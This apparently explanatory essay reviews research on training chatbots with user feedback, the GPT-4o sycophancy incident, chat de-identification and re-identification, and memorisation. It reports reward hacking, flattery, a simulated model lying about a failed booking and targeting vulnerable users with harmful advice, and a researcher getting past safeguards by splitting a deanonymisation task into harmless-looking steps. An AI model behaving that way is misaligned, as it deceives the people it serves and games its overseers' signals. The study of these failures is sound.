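Praise can also mislead. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that prompts whose replies drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Users tended to praise the model for complying with improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise as encouragement. Meta's reward model learned a related bias and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

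Software also misreads reactions. In conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it marked did contain some. Jin and colleagues used a different model and instructions, so their error rate may be lower, but their percentages are still estimates.

A user's reaction can mislead even when it is read correctly, because users can judge only what they can see. The tenant might well thank ChatGPT for the made-up fourteen-day deadline. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small models that trained every night on the day's successful attempts at a task. In one condition, a second model read simulated users' reactions to decide which attempts had succeeded. In a customer service test, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The second model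 read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

In a separate shopping test, models performed worse when more of their training examples were failures (a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 two-week runs). The 80% figure wouldn't apply to ChatGPT, since both the users and the task were artificial, but the same thing can happen wherever people are polite and can't check the answer.

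### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Training rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, which Meta measured with reward models trained on expert annotators' comparisons. The versions differed in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions. Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

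| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| **Moderate** | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| **Aggressive** | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version raised the number of hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

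The trained versions sounded more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving, because replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Developers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model scores well for the wrong reasons. Both trained versions ended about half as many replies with a question. Many of the dropped questions were probably like "How can I help you further?", but the best reply to the tenant also depended on asking where his flat was.

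Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score from Meta's reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts that users gave. Helpfulness fell even though Meta could predict quite accurately what people would love.

### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o that it released on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

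In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it explained in a second account that the update had combined several changes, including to memory and the use of fresher data, and had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that in combination they may have contributed to the flattery. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

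So OpenAI didn't claim that the thumbs alone caused the flattery. It could have tested this by training the same model with and without the new reward, but it published no such comparison. Nor did it explain what made up the main reward signal, so it's unclear whether raters' judgements had been holding the flattery back. Signs of trouble also predate the update. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated New York Times investigation, OpenAI's leaders were getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

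The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations behind the company's release decisions measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive signals. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

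The New York Times account, as The Decoder summarises it, is more critical. A model version called "HH" internally won the A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but management put engagement first. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, but in both, OpenAI gave users' reactions more weight than experts' doubts.

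The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this mistake because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings as the training. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it again in the test.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may help less than it seems, since HH reportedly won because people came back. Some users also stayed attached to GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day when OpenAI decided to retire it in February 2026, and that users protested partly because its replacement seemed cold.

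### Can a model single out the users who reward bad replies?

A few months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether user feedback could teach models worse behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they repeatedly trained small models on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one test, the model's booking tool failed but users couldn't see the error, and the model learned to tell them it had made the booking. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement.

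Most real people wouldn't reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who did so to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their character and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. After the training, it scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some tests, but in the booking test the model stopped lying and began talking people out of booking.

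The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, and the models were small and are now old, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products. But a chatbot with a memory of its users has the kind of information such targeting requires. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations on Claude.ai that could disempower people in ways they would regret. It reports that the conversations flagged as moderate or severe received thumbs-up more often than average. These were a small share of all conversations, and people who rely heavily on a chatbot may also click more. Even so, a company that trained on these clicks without correcting them would reward conversations that could disempower people.

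### Learning from what users write next

A user who replies "No, I'm in Germany" shows what went wrong, which a thumbs-down doesn't do. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, turned such messages into preference data. They asked a model to revise its earlier reply in light of the user's complaint, then trained it to prefer the revision to the original. They also gave it a short profile of each user, based on their earlier conversations.

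When an AI judge compared the model's replies with the original ChatGPT replies in WildChat, the model's win rate rose from 32.5% before training to 52.0% after. But a version that rewrote the replies without seeing the complaints reached 46.3%, so the complaints accounted for only about 6 of the 20 points. The method also used a reward model to discard revisions that scored lower than the original, and without this filter the gain almost disappeared.

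Liu and colleagues got mixed results from a similar idea. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to thousands of prompts that had led to complaints, then trained smaller models on those replies. On a test of short questions, a model called Vicuna scored 6.86 when the new replies took the complaints into account and 6.38 when they didn't. On a harder test with longer, more detailed questions, it scored 23.4 when they did and 28.0 when they didn't. This may be because a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

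*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the usual evaluations hide the value of feedback. In 1,000 examples from real conversations, a large model addressed the user's complaint 89% of the time when it was given the complaint and 70% of the time when it wasn't. In cases where only the reply written with the complaint solved the problem, an AI judge that compared the two replies without seeing the complaint preferred the corrected one just 34% of the time.

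The figures from real conversations are shaky, because the AI that checked whether a reply had solved the problem agreed with people only a little more than chance (a kappa of 0.24). The researchers also damaged good answers on purpose, so that they knew what the mistake was. The AI checker agreed with people much more on these (0.81), and feedback still raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96%. So it is fairly well established that a complaint helps a model repair the reply in question. Teaching a model to answer other people better is harder, partly because only about half of the real complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For instance, a user who asks for a pasta recipe may only later mention wanting a vegan one.

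Newer methods need neither raters nor a separate reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show a model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in its earlier reply:

signal = log(probability after seeing the next message / probability before)

Suppose the tenant asks for a one-sentence answer and complains when the reply opens with "Great question!" If the probability of that opening falls from 0.4 to 0.1 once the model has seen the complaint, the signal is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes the opening less likely. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on a general test rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller model gained eight points on that test but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions.

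Developers can also train a reward model on users' reactions instead of raters' comparisons. According to *WildReward* (2026), reward models trained on real conversations matched or beat conventional ones on standard tests, including some models with many times more parameters.

### Training on live use

The coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of collecting users' reactions, adjusting the model, testing it and releasing it again, sometimes every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

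Composer also learned to exploit its reward. The team left examples with invalid requests to other programs out of training, so Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's reward therefore made Composer ask more questions, whereas hearts made Meta's chatbot ask fewer, and neither change was based on what users needed to be asked.

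Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because people trying to get work done notice when the model doesn't help. This is plausible for programmers, who can run the code, but less convincing for a lonely person who enjoys being agreed with, or for a tenant who learns only later, from his landlady's lawyer, that the model invented a deadline.

### Do companies still need trained raters?

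Trained raters can compare replies, check claims and mark down flattery, which isn't aimed at them. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. In Meta's experiment, the score based on annotators' judgements revealed the loss of helpfulness. But part of that loss may only reflect a difference between what annotators and users like. Han and colleagues argue that annotators apply guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities.

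*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research finding that raters are more likely to prefer a reply that matches the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how training can strengthen such a preference. Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over an honest one 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. With the β of 0.02 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, fully optimizing the training goal would multiply the odds of flattery by e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but it can still turn a bias too small to notice in the ratings into an obvious one in the model.

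Users and raters both tend to reward agreement, so replacing users with raters won't solve the problem alone. It makes more sense to ask each group about what it can judge. Users know whether the code ran and whether the letter was what they wanted. Raters with the right expertise can tell whether a legal deadline exists, and raters with clear instructions can look for flattery.

That is a good case for trained judgement, but a weaker one for giving raters private conversations. The experts who felt something was off about GPT-4o had talked to the model themselves. OpenAI could also test for flattery by inventing a tenant who is plainly in the wrong and checking whether ChatGPT agrees with him. Models can often distinguish invented prompts from real ones, so the company would still want to check some real conversations, though far fewer than it would need for training.

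## Does removing names make a conversation anonymous?

Removing names makes a conversation harder to trace, but it isn't enough to make it anonymous, because the writer's job, town, illness and family can still point to one person. A company de-identifies a conversation by removing account details and personal identifiers, such as names and phone numbers. The conversation is anonymous only if nobody could realistically work out who it is about, which depends on the reader as well as the text. Re-identification means working out who a de-identified text is about.

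### How Privacy Filter works

OpenAI runs a version of its Privacy Filter on ChatGPT conversations before contractors see them. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the filter as a way to mask personal information in training data. In April 2026, the company released a version that anyone can download, along with a model card, which explains how the model works and how it performed in tests. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so a hospital could filter its records without sending them anywhere.

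Older filters mostly search for fixed patterns, such as an @ sign in the middle of a string. Privacy Filter started out as a text predictor, like a chat model. OpenAI (2026) then replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that labels every token in a text. The filter uses the words on both sides of a token, so "call me on" before a number or "is my landline" after it can help the filter recognize a phone number.

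The labels cover eight categories: names of private people, street addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each of these labels also shows whether a token begins an identifier, continues it, ends it or makes up the whole of it. With one more label for ordinary text, there are 33 labels (8 × 4 + 1), and the model estimates the probability of each one for every token.

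The filter then joins the labels into spans, or unbroken stretches of text. Suppose the tenant types "Lindenstrasse 12 Leipzig" and each word is one token. The model gives "Lindenstrasse" a 90% chance of beginning an address and "Leipzig" an 80% chance of ending one, but it gives "12" a 55% chance of being ordinary text and a 45% chance of being inside an address. If the filter chose the likeliest label for each token separately, it would label "12" as ordinary text between the beginning and end of an address, which is impossible in an unbroken span.

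To avoid this, the filter compares whole sequences of labels and allows only those that form complete spans. Labeling all three tokens as one address scores 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.8, or about 0.32. The filter also allows a sequence that labels the street and the city as two separate addresses with an ordinary number between them. If those two address labels have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.15, that sequence scores 0.08 × 0.55 × 0.15, or about 0.007. The first sequence scores higher, so the filter masks the whole address. These probabilities are invented, and the real filter also adds bonuses and penalties for starting, continuing and ending a span, which developers can adjust to mask more or less text.

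Finally, the filter replaces each span with the name of its category. The tenant's message might then read: "I'm a nurse and I need my deposit before my heart operation on DATE. My landlady, NAME, lives below me at ADDRESS." The filter has no category for jobs, illnesses or family relationships, and OpenAI designed it to keep context that isn't strongly linked to a person. Raters need such context, but here they also learn from it that a nurse with a heart condition lives above his landlady. OpenAI says in its announcement that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool".

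### How much does the filter miss?

A filter's recall is the share of the personal identifiers in a text that it finds. Its precision is the share of the items it marks that are personal identifiers. OpenAI reports a recall of 98% and a precision of 94% on its main benchmark, a large collection of artificial texts called PII-Masking-300k.

OpenAI also wrote harder tests to see how much the filter relies on clues such as "This is my home landline number". In some examples the clue came just before the identifier, in others just after it, and in others there was no clue at all. Recall varied a great deal:

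| Identifier | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Email addresses** | 96% | 100% | 97% |
| **Names** | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| **Secrets, such as passwords** | 36% | 71% | 42% |
| **Phone numbers** | 32% | 92% | 57% |
| **Dates** | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| **Street addresses** | 21% | 41% | 37% |
| **All eight categories** | 58% | 86% | 71% |

The test without clues is harsh, because even a person might not recognise a bare string of digits as a phone number, but chat users do write like this. If ChatGPT asks for the landlady's address, the tenant may reply with only the address. The clue is then in ChatGPT's question, and the filter can use it only if the company feeds in both sides of the conversation together. The results for street addresses are the most worrying, because the filter missed more than half of the addresses even with a clue directly before them.

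In another test, the writer said that "marigold" would stand for an electricity account number and gave the number much later. The further the number was from that explanation, the more often the filter missed it.

The filter does worse in many languages other than English. With the clue in front, recall was 96% in English but between about 72% (Turkish) and 82% (Korean) in eleven other languages. The 96% doesn't match the 86% for English in the table above, although both appear to come from the same 1,181 examples. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

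A filter with high recall can still miss identifiers in a large share of conversations. Suppose a conversation contains five identifiers, and the filter finds each one independently with a probability of 0.863. It would find all five about 48% of the time (0.863⁵), so more than half of such conversations would reach a rater with at least one identifier. The filter would find all five in about 80% of conversations at the higher English figure of 0.956, and in about 90% at the main benchmark's 0.98.

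In practice the misses won't be independent. If the filter fails to recognise an unusual surname, it may miss it all five times it appears. More conversations would then have every name removed, but the misses would repeatedly affect the same people. OpenAI warns that the filter may miss uncommon names, names that follow regional conventions, and initials, so people with the rarest names, who are the easiest to look up, may get the least protection.

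Tests by outsiders were less favourable. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tried the public version on 32 sets of texts in 14 languages. On most of the sets that contained personal information, the filter found between 70% and 85% of the identifiers, but only 31% to 54% of what it marked was correct. Uppala counted an identifier as found only if the filter marked exactly the right characters, so some of the misses were partial. Names and street addresses were again harder to find than email addresses and phone numbers. The filter scored close to zero on names in Persian and Ukrainian, but those names came from news and encyclopaedic text, and many presumably belonged to public figures, whose names the filter is meant to leave unmarked.

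*Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (Steele, 2026) reports the lowest recall, 10% on web pages and 38% on health records, from a test on more than 500 real documents. Steele works for Tonic.ai, which sells its own filter and chose the documents, so the test may show Privacy Filter at its worst. Even so, real documents are plausibly harder than artificial ones. When Steele made the filter more sensitive, it found 14 of 15 identifiers in four short examples, but it marked five times as much text and mistook words such as "our" and "please" for people's names.

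None of these figures measures the filter that OpenAI uses on ChatGPT conversations, because the company has fine-tuned its internal version (trained it further for a particular purpose). On a collection of artificial medical and legal questions, fine-tuning on a tenth of the examples raised the public version's recall from 80% to 96%. The internal version may therefore miss much less than the public one, but OpenAI gives no test results for it, and some of the prompts that Cox saw still contained personal information.

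### What people disclose besides their names

Even a filter that caught every identifier would leave in much that people would want to keep private. *Trust No Bot* used GPT-4 to label the topics of 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject that identifier filters aren't designed to catch, such as drug use or sexual preferences. One user asked how to dose cannabis milk, and another mentioned feeling lonely during their parents' divorce. Either message could be embarrassing, even without a name in it, if someone recognised the writer.

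A commercial filter also found personal identifiers in more than 70% of the conversations, even though WildChat's creators had already filtered the data. That figure overstates the risk, because it includes names of organisations and fictional characters, and bits of code wrongly flagged as web addresses. But some finds were serious, including a real passport number.

People often disclosed identifiers while working on a document rather than while talking about themselves. Nearly half of the translation requests contained identifiers, probably because people who want a letter translated paste in the whole thing. This also exposes the people mentioned in the text. One user pasted a business message about a price that a named person had accepted. Another asked for a recommendation letter and included the student's grade.

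Names in fiction are hard to filter, and better software may not solve the problem. Many WildChat users asked for erotic stories, and a filter can't distinguish an invented character from the user's actual neighbour. Masking every name would spoil harmless stories for the rater, but leaving them all in could expose a real person who doesn't know the story exists.

These shares don't necessarily apply to ChatGPT, since WildChat is a skewed sample and the researchers used only its English conversations. But the memories ChatGPT saves about its users are often private too. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. It found that 28% contained personal data as European privacy law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without being asked, so many people may not know what a rater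 could read about them.

### How ordinary details add up

A few facts from the tenant's memory summary were enough to single him out within Leipzig. Information theory measures each fact's contribution in bits. A fact true of a share p of people provides log₂(1/p) bits, so a fact that halves the group provides one bit. Singling out one of Germany's roughly 83 million inhabitants takes about 26 bits.

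The tenant's conversation about his deposit mentions his operation. If one person in a thousand is about to have that operation, 83,000 people in Germany fit. The memory summary then adds his city, his job and his divorce:

| Fact | Share of people | Bits | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is about to have this operation** | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 83,000 |
| **Lives in Leipzig** | 1 in 138 | 7.1 | 600 |
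| **Is a nurse** | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 6 |
| **Is getting divorced** | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.06 |

The facts add up to about 30 bits, more than enough to single him out. A result below one means a second person with all four characteristics is unlikely, so anyone who finds a match has probably found the tenant. As before, most of the proportions are guesses, and the calculation treats the facts as unrelated. Related facts add less information. For example, once a rater knows he is a nurse, learning that he works nights narrows the group only a little.

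Although he is the only person who fits, he isn't necessarily easy to find, because there is no public list of people awaiting heart surgery. Someone who wanted to identify him would have to start from facts that are on the web, such as a hospital's staff page or a photograph of his choir, and would then learn about the operation and the divorce from the conversation. The details that identify a person are often harmless on their own, which may be why people share them freely. Once someone has found the tenant, Mrs Keller is easy to find too, because she lives in the same building.

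Chatbots also draw out more detail than search engines. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who mentions knee pain. A search engine returns links, but a chatbot may ask how the injury happened, and the user may reply with a date, a place and a sport.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra detail makes a person's posts easier to link. The researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit film fans' posts into two sets and used language models to work out which sets belonged to the same person. They adjusted the method so that 90% of its matches were right. It then matched 3% of the people who had mentioned one film in both sets, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

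### What happened when researchers tried to identify people

This danger existed before chatbots. In 2006 the internet company AOL published users' search histories without their names, and the release became a standard example of failed anonymisation. Ko and colleagues later chose 40 of those histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests but didn't obviously identify the user. An AI agent with web access named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources.

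Language models made it easier to identify people from text without names. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed, according to Lermen and colleagues, that models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text. In the 2026 experiments, models also searched the web for the person who matched such a profile.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI had asked professionals how they used AI at work, with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 interviews, out of 125 with scientists, that seemed to describe published work. A model with web search found the publication in six cases. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee, while a paper with several authors only narrowed the possibilities to those authors.

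Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li got around the models' safety rules by dividing the job into harmless-looking steps, such as finding a paper that matches a description.

The scientists had reason to care, since some had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own skills. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is a fair answer about consent, but the interviewer had assured participants in another part of the study that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, so some of them may have expected more protection than they got.

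Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 scientists from the same collection and named the wrong person in two cases. As in Li's study, nobody could check the matches against a list of participants, so even the successes are judgements. To get firmer figures, they took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and got 25 wrong, for $1 to $4 per person. Most chat users should be harder to identify, because these users had never tried to hide their identities and the summaries drew on their whole posting history.

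*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), a larger study, gives a better idea of how many people are at risk. Wen and Li searched for the participants in all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that were consistent across repeated attempts. They again had no list of the participants' identities to check against, so they also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models named the right person in 47–48% of these. Counting only their confident answers, the models identified an average of 51% of professors but 6% of actors. Professors are easier to identify because few people share a research topic, while large casts share the same film credits.

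Wen and Li also tested whether masking helps. They took 143 of the artificial interviews in which at least one of twelve model set-ups had identified the person, and masked the remaining names and similar details with Presidio, a widely used Microsoft filter. The average success rate fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average to 34%. But some models treated the clashing details as transcription errors and still named the right person. Replacing details would also make the text less useful to raters, who can't judge whether a reply fits the facts if those facts have been changed.

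All these people had some public presence, and the interviewers had asked them about their work. Ordinary chats may be much less revealing. Ko and colleagues started with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from a research group, used a model to pick out 30 conversations that raised privacy issues, and masked names, email addresses and file paths. An AI agent given all 30 together identified one person by combining their workplace, research topic, rough location, role and the timing of events. The researchers could confirm the match because the group had at most twelve users. Most of the other conversations led only to a broad group of people. The study is too small to show how common such cases are, but its conversations are closer to what raters see than the material in the other experiments, and the agent identified far fewer people than in the studies of scientists and forum users.

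### What could a casual rater do?

A rater who spends about twelve minutes reading each conversation is unlikely to identify anyone on purpose. The main risk is that the rater happens to know the person.

A rough calculation shows how often raters might read a conversation from someone they know. Suppose 500 raters each read 10,000 conversations a year, or five million in total, and each rater knows 500 people who use ChatGPT. If OpenAI picked conversations at random from its 900 million users, one in 1.8 million would come from someone the rater knows, which is about three a year. If raters read only conversations in their own language, from a pool of 50 million users, there would be about 50 a year. The rater would still have to recognise the person, which is much more likely with a memory summary than with a question about pasta. Counting people mentioned in conversations increases the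 number, because a rater may know Mrs Keller but not the tenant who wrote about her.

Li also tried the search with ordinary chatbots, without writing any code, and it worked about as well. A curious rater with no special skill could now do the same in a few minutes by copying a conversation into a chatbot with web access, which is another reason to ban AI tools from rating work.

### What could a determined insider do?

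An employee who can search users' accounts may not need AI to find out who wrote a de-identified conversation. The conversation is a copy, and the company may still store the original under the user's name. The employee could search the originals for a distinctive sentence that the filter left unchanged. Removing the username therefore protects the tenant from the company's staff only if the people who handle rating tasks can't search users' accounts.

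Even if the tenant has deleted the original, an insider could compare the copy with the tenant's other conversations. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* They converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matched each anonymous conversation to the most similar ones from known users.

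The method correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of the people who used AI to write software and had a known history, and for up to about 10% of WildChat users with a known history. At these settings it also wrongly matched 10% of users with no history, so an insider would have to sort real matches from false ones. The programmers were probably easier to match because they kept returning to the same project and there were only about 30 of them. But random guessing would have correctly matched at most 5% of the programmers and 1% of the WildChat users. Software that rewrote the prompts to hide names and writing style made almost no difference.

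An insider at a labelling firm wouldn't normally have the account histories. But Pham and colleagues could also group anonymous conversations by author much better than chance, without knowing who wrote them. Someone who had saved thousands of rating tasks could try the same grouping and then combine the details within each group, such as the tenant's job from one conversation and his street from another.

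Insiders could also re-identify people by accident. Ko and colleagues gave AI agents two tables of ten records each, one with identities and one without. One person appeared in both. The researchers asked only for a routine business analysis, but Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70–80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. When the researchers added an instruction to protect privacy, the rates fell to 7% for Claude 4.5 and zero for GPT-5. A company that has agents analyse de-identified chats alongside its customer records should give them such an instruction and check whether they follow it.

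### What could a thief with AI tools do?

A thief who steals a labelling firm's files has no account histories, but can run a search on every conversation with no supervisor to notice. At Li's price, searching a million conversations would cost up to $500,000. The thief could pay much less by first using a cheap model to discard conversations about things like recipes and homework, as Li discarded the interviews that mentioned no publication.

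AI companies can train their models to refuse such requests and can block customers who keep making them. But a thief can download a model and run it privately. Two downloadable models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's tests. A thief can also use a model's confidence to judge which names are likely to be correct. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, between 89% and 97% of high-confidence names were correct.

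That accuracy would fall if most people in the stolen file were impossible to find, because every extra search is another chance to name the wrong person. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = m × c / (m × c + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of writers whom the thief could find. For those writers, c is the chance that the thief names the right person and w is the chance that the thief names a wrong one. For writers the thief couldn't find, f is the chance that the thief names anyone. Suppose c is 30% and both w and f are 1%. If the thief could find every writer, 97% of the names would be right. If the thief could find only one writer in a hundred, 23% would be right.

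A thief trying to identify users could avoid most false matches by acting only on the strongest ones. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 was findable, their method could find 9% of the findable people with 90% of its matches correct. However, they tested it on Reddit users with long posting histories, and a single chat contains much less information about its user.

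Even a low success rate could harm many people. If a thief could identify the writer of one conversation in 2,000, a million stolen conversations would expose 500 people, and a blackmailer would need only a few who had written about an affair or an illness. People the thief wrongly identified could suffer too, since they would have to convince an employer or a spouse that the conversation wasn't theirs.

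The risk of identification also grows the longer the text is stored. In Wen and Li's sample of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified up to 95%. Li also expects more of the scientists to become identifiable as they publish the projects they described. Anthropic may keep de-identified conversations for up to five years, so a conversation stored in 2026 could still be there to search with the tools of 2031.

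## Can a trained model repeat what users wrote?

A trained model can repeat some of what users wrote, but the risk depends on how the company used the conversation. A model may later reproduce parts of a text it learned to imitate, but it seldom does so if it only received scores based on a rater's choices. If a model memorises a private detail, it could reveal that detail to anyone who types the right question, whereas a leak from a labelling firm exposes users to whoever gets the files.

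### How do researchers test for memorisation?

Memorisation means that a model has stored particular training text that someone can extract. Training may have made one continuation very likely, even though the weights contain no searchable copy of the tenant's conversation. If a model completes "Mrs Keller's phone number is" with her real number, which it couldn't have guessed, it has memorised the number.

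Getting a model to produce training text is called extraction. Researchers usually give the model the beginning of a text and see whether it writes the rest. They also have to rule out good guesses, since any competent model can finish "Yours" with "sincerely". *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared each model with a control model that hadn't trained on the text. It counted a text as memorised if the model's completion differed from the original by no more than about a tenth of its characters and the control model's completion differed by more.

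Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Many tests check whether the model predicts the record unusually well. Researchers report the AUROC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a random training record than to a random record the model never trained on. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The tester must already have the text and learns only that the company trained on it. *Leaky Students* (2026) points out that this fact can itself be sensitive. Having a conversation in a training collection about suicide would be sensitive, but having used ChatGPT isn't very sensitive. The tenant might want to run such a test himself to check whether OpenAI respected his opt-out.

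### Text that the model imitates

Supervised fine-tuning carries the most obvious risk because it trains the model to reproduce the exact text of its examples. But developers commonly calculate the loss only on the reply, according to *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025). The model then receives the user's message as input but isn't trained to reproduce it.

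This makes a large difference, as OpenAI's own researchers found. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, trained a downloadable OpenAI model to sort bank customers' questions. They added 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit code that always appeared in the reply. In one version of the data, the customer's message contained the code too. In another, the researchers had replaced it there with "[redacted]". After training, they hid the code and checked how highly the model ranked the correct one among all 10,000 possibilities:

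exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank)

A model that ranks the correct code first gets the maximum exposure of about 13.3, while a model that guesses would typically rank it 5,000th and get 1. The median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances in training when the customer's message contained the code, but reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the message lacked it.

This is probably because a model can copy a code that appears in the message, and copying works for every customer, so the model doesn't have to store the code. If the code is missing from the message, the model can reduce its loss only by learning which code belongs to which customer.

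This is fairly reassuring about Mrs Keller's phone number if the tenant pasted it in and ChatGPT repeated it in his letter. But if a privacy filter removed her number from his message and missed it in ChatGPT's letter, the training example would resemble the ones that the model memorised. The same could happen if ChatGPT took a fact from the memory summary and the company left the summary out of the training example. Both risks are inferences, because Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test filters or memory summaries. A company could guard against the filter's mistake by checking that any identifier it removes from one side of a conversation is also gone from the other.

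Users' words are harder to extract from a trained model if the training loss excludes them. In one experiment, *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that excluding them made it infeasible to extract training questions. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when an attacker had tampered with the training, excluding them reduced extraction but didn't eliminate it.

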